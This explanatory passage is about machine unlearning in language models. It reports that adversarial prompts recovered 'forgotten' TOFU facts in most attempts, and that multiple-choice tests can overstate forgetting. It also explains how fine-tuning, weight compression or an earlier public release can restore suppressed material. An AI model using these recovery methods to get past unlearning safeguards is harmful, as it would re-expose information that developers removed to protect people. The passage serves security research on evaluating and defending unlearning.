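The study, a collaboration with the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested six methods on TOFU. 何 (2026), in *AI 遺忘機制破功 微軟研究揭對抗提示洩漏率逾七成*, lists them as NPO, SimNPO, RMU, AltPO, SPUL and ICUL. The list doesn't include plain gradient ascent or joint ascent-descent; the closest methods are NPO and SimNPO. AltPO combines a similar objective with training on alternative answers. SPUL and ICUL work through the prompt, so they can't remove anything from the model's own weights.

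Hostile prompts recovered the target information in 72.8% to 84.3% of attempts on models unlearned with the four methods that change the weights. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) gives the same upper figure. The rate was 87.5% without unlearning, so the methods lowered it by only 3.2 to 14.7 percentage points. A model never trained on the target information would be a useful second comparison, since it would show how often a guess counts as a recovery.

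Success depended heavily on prompt style. The most effective style succeeded 86.6% of the time on average, while multiple-choice prompts succeeded only 45% to 70% of the time. Multiple-choice tests can therefore make forgetting look more complete than it is.

Prompts in seven other languages recovered information in only 33 of 1,116 attempts, or about 3%. The models learned about the authors from English text and may never have been able to answer well in another language, so the low rate doesn't necessarily mean that unlearning works better in those languages. The model that still described Harry Potter in Russian was probably trained on text about him in several languages.

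These results limit how far the birthday experiment generalises. TOFU's facts also came from fine-tuning, yet much of the information remained after NPO. The difference may come from the method, since NPO's updates weaken during unlearning while joint ascent-descent's stay strong, or from the data, since TOFU's answers contain much more than a single year. Running both tests on the same models would help to settle this, but nobody has done so yet.

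### Is suppression enough?

Whether suppression is enough depends on who might try to recover the material and what access they have. Deeb and Roger distinguish ordinary use from deliberate attacks. Suppression may be enough to stop a coding assistant from inventing package names, because its users have no reason to bring the behaviour back.

A model is easier to protect against deliberate attacks when the developer runs it on its own servers, because users can send prompts but can't inspect or edit the weights. The developer can also filter the output, watch for suspicious accounts and change the model if someone finds a weakness. Suppression can be a useful layer of protection in this setting, but the Microsoft results suggest that it shouldn't be the only one. A developer that lets customers fine-tune the model loses part of this advantage, since even harmless training data can bring back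 suppressed material.

Once a model's weights are public, the developer can't recall them or control how people use them. Anyone can train the model further, and training on 20 examples or a few hundred facts takes very little compute. Compressing the weights to make the model cheaper to run can also restore suppressed material. *Reversing unlearning with compression techniques* examines this effect for joint ascent-descent, SimNPO and RMU.

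Safety may not require complete removal. If recovering a fact took as much work as learning it from another source, the unlearned model would give an attacker no real help. Deeb and Roger accept that making information hard enough to reach could be sufficient, but note that this is difficult to verify because testers can't try every attack. They also tested a model trained with RepNoise, a method designed to hinder harmful fine-tuning. After searching widely over learning rates and training lengths, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

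Unlearning also offers little protection if the original weights are already public. An attacker could just download the earlier version, which never unlearned anything.
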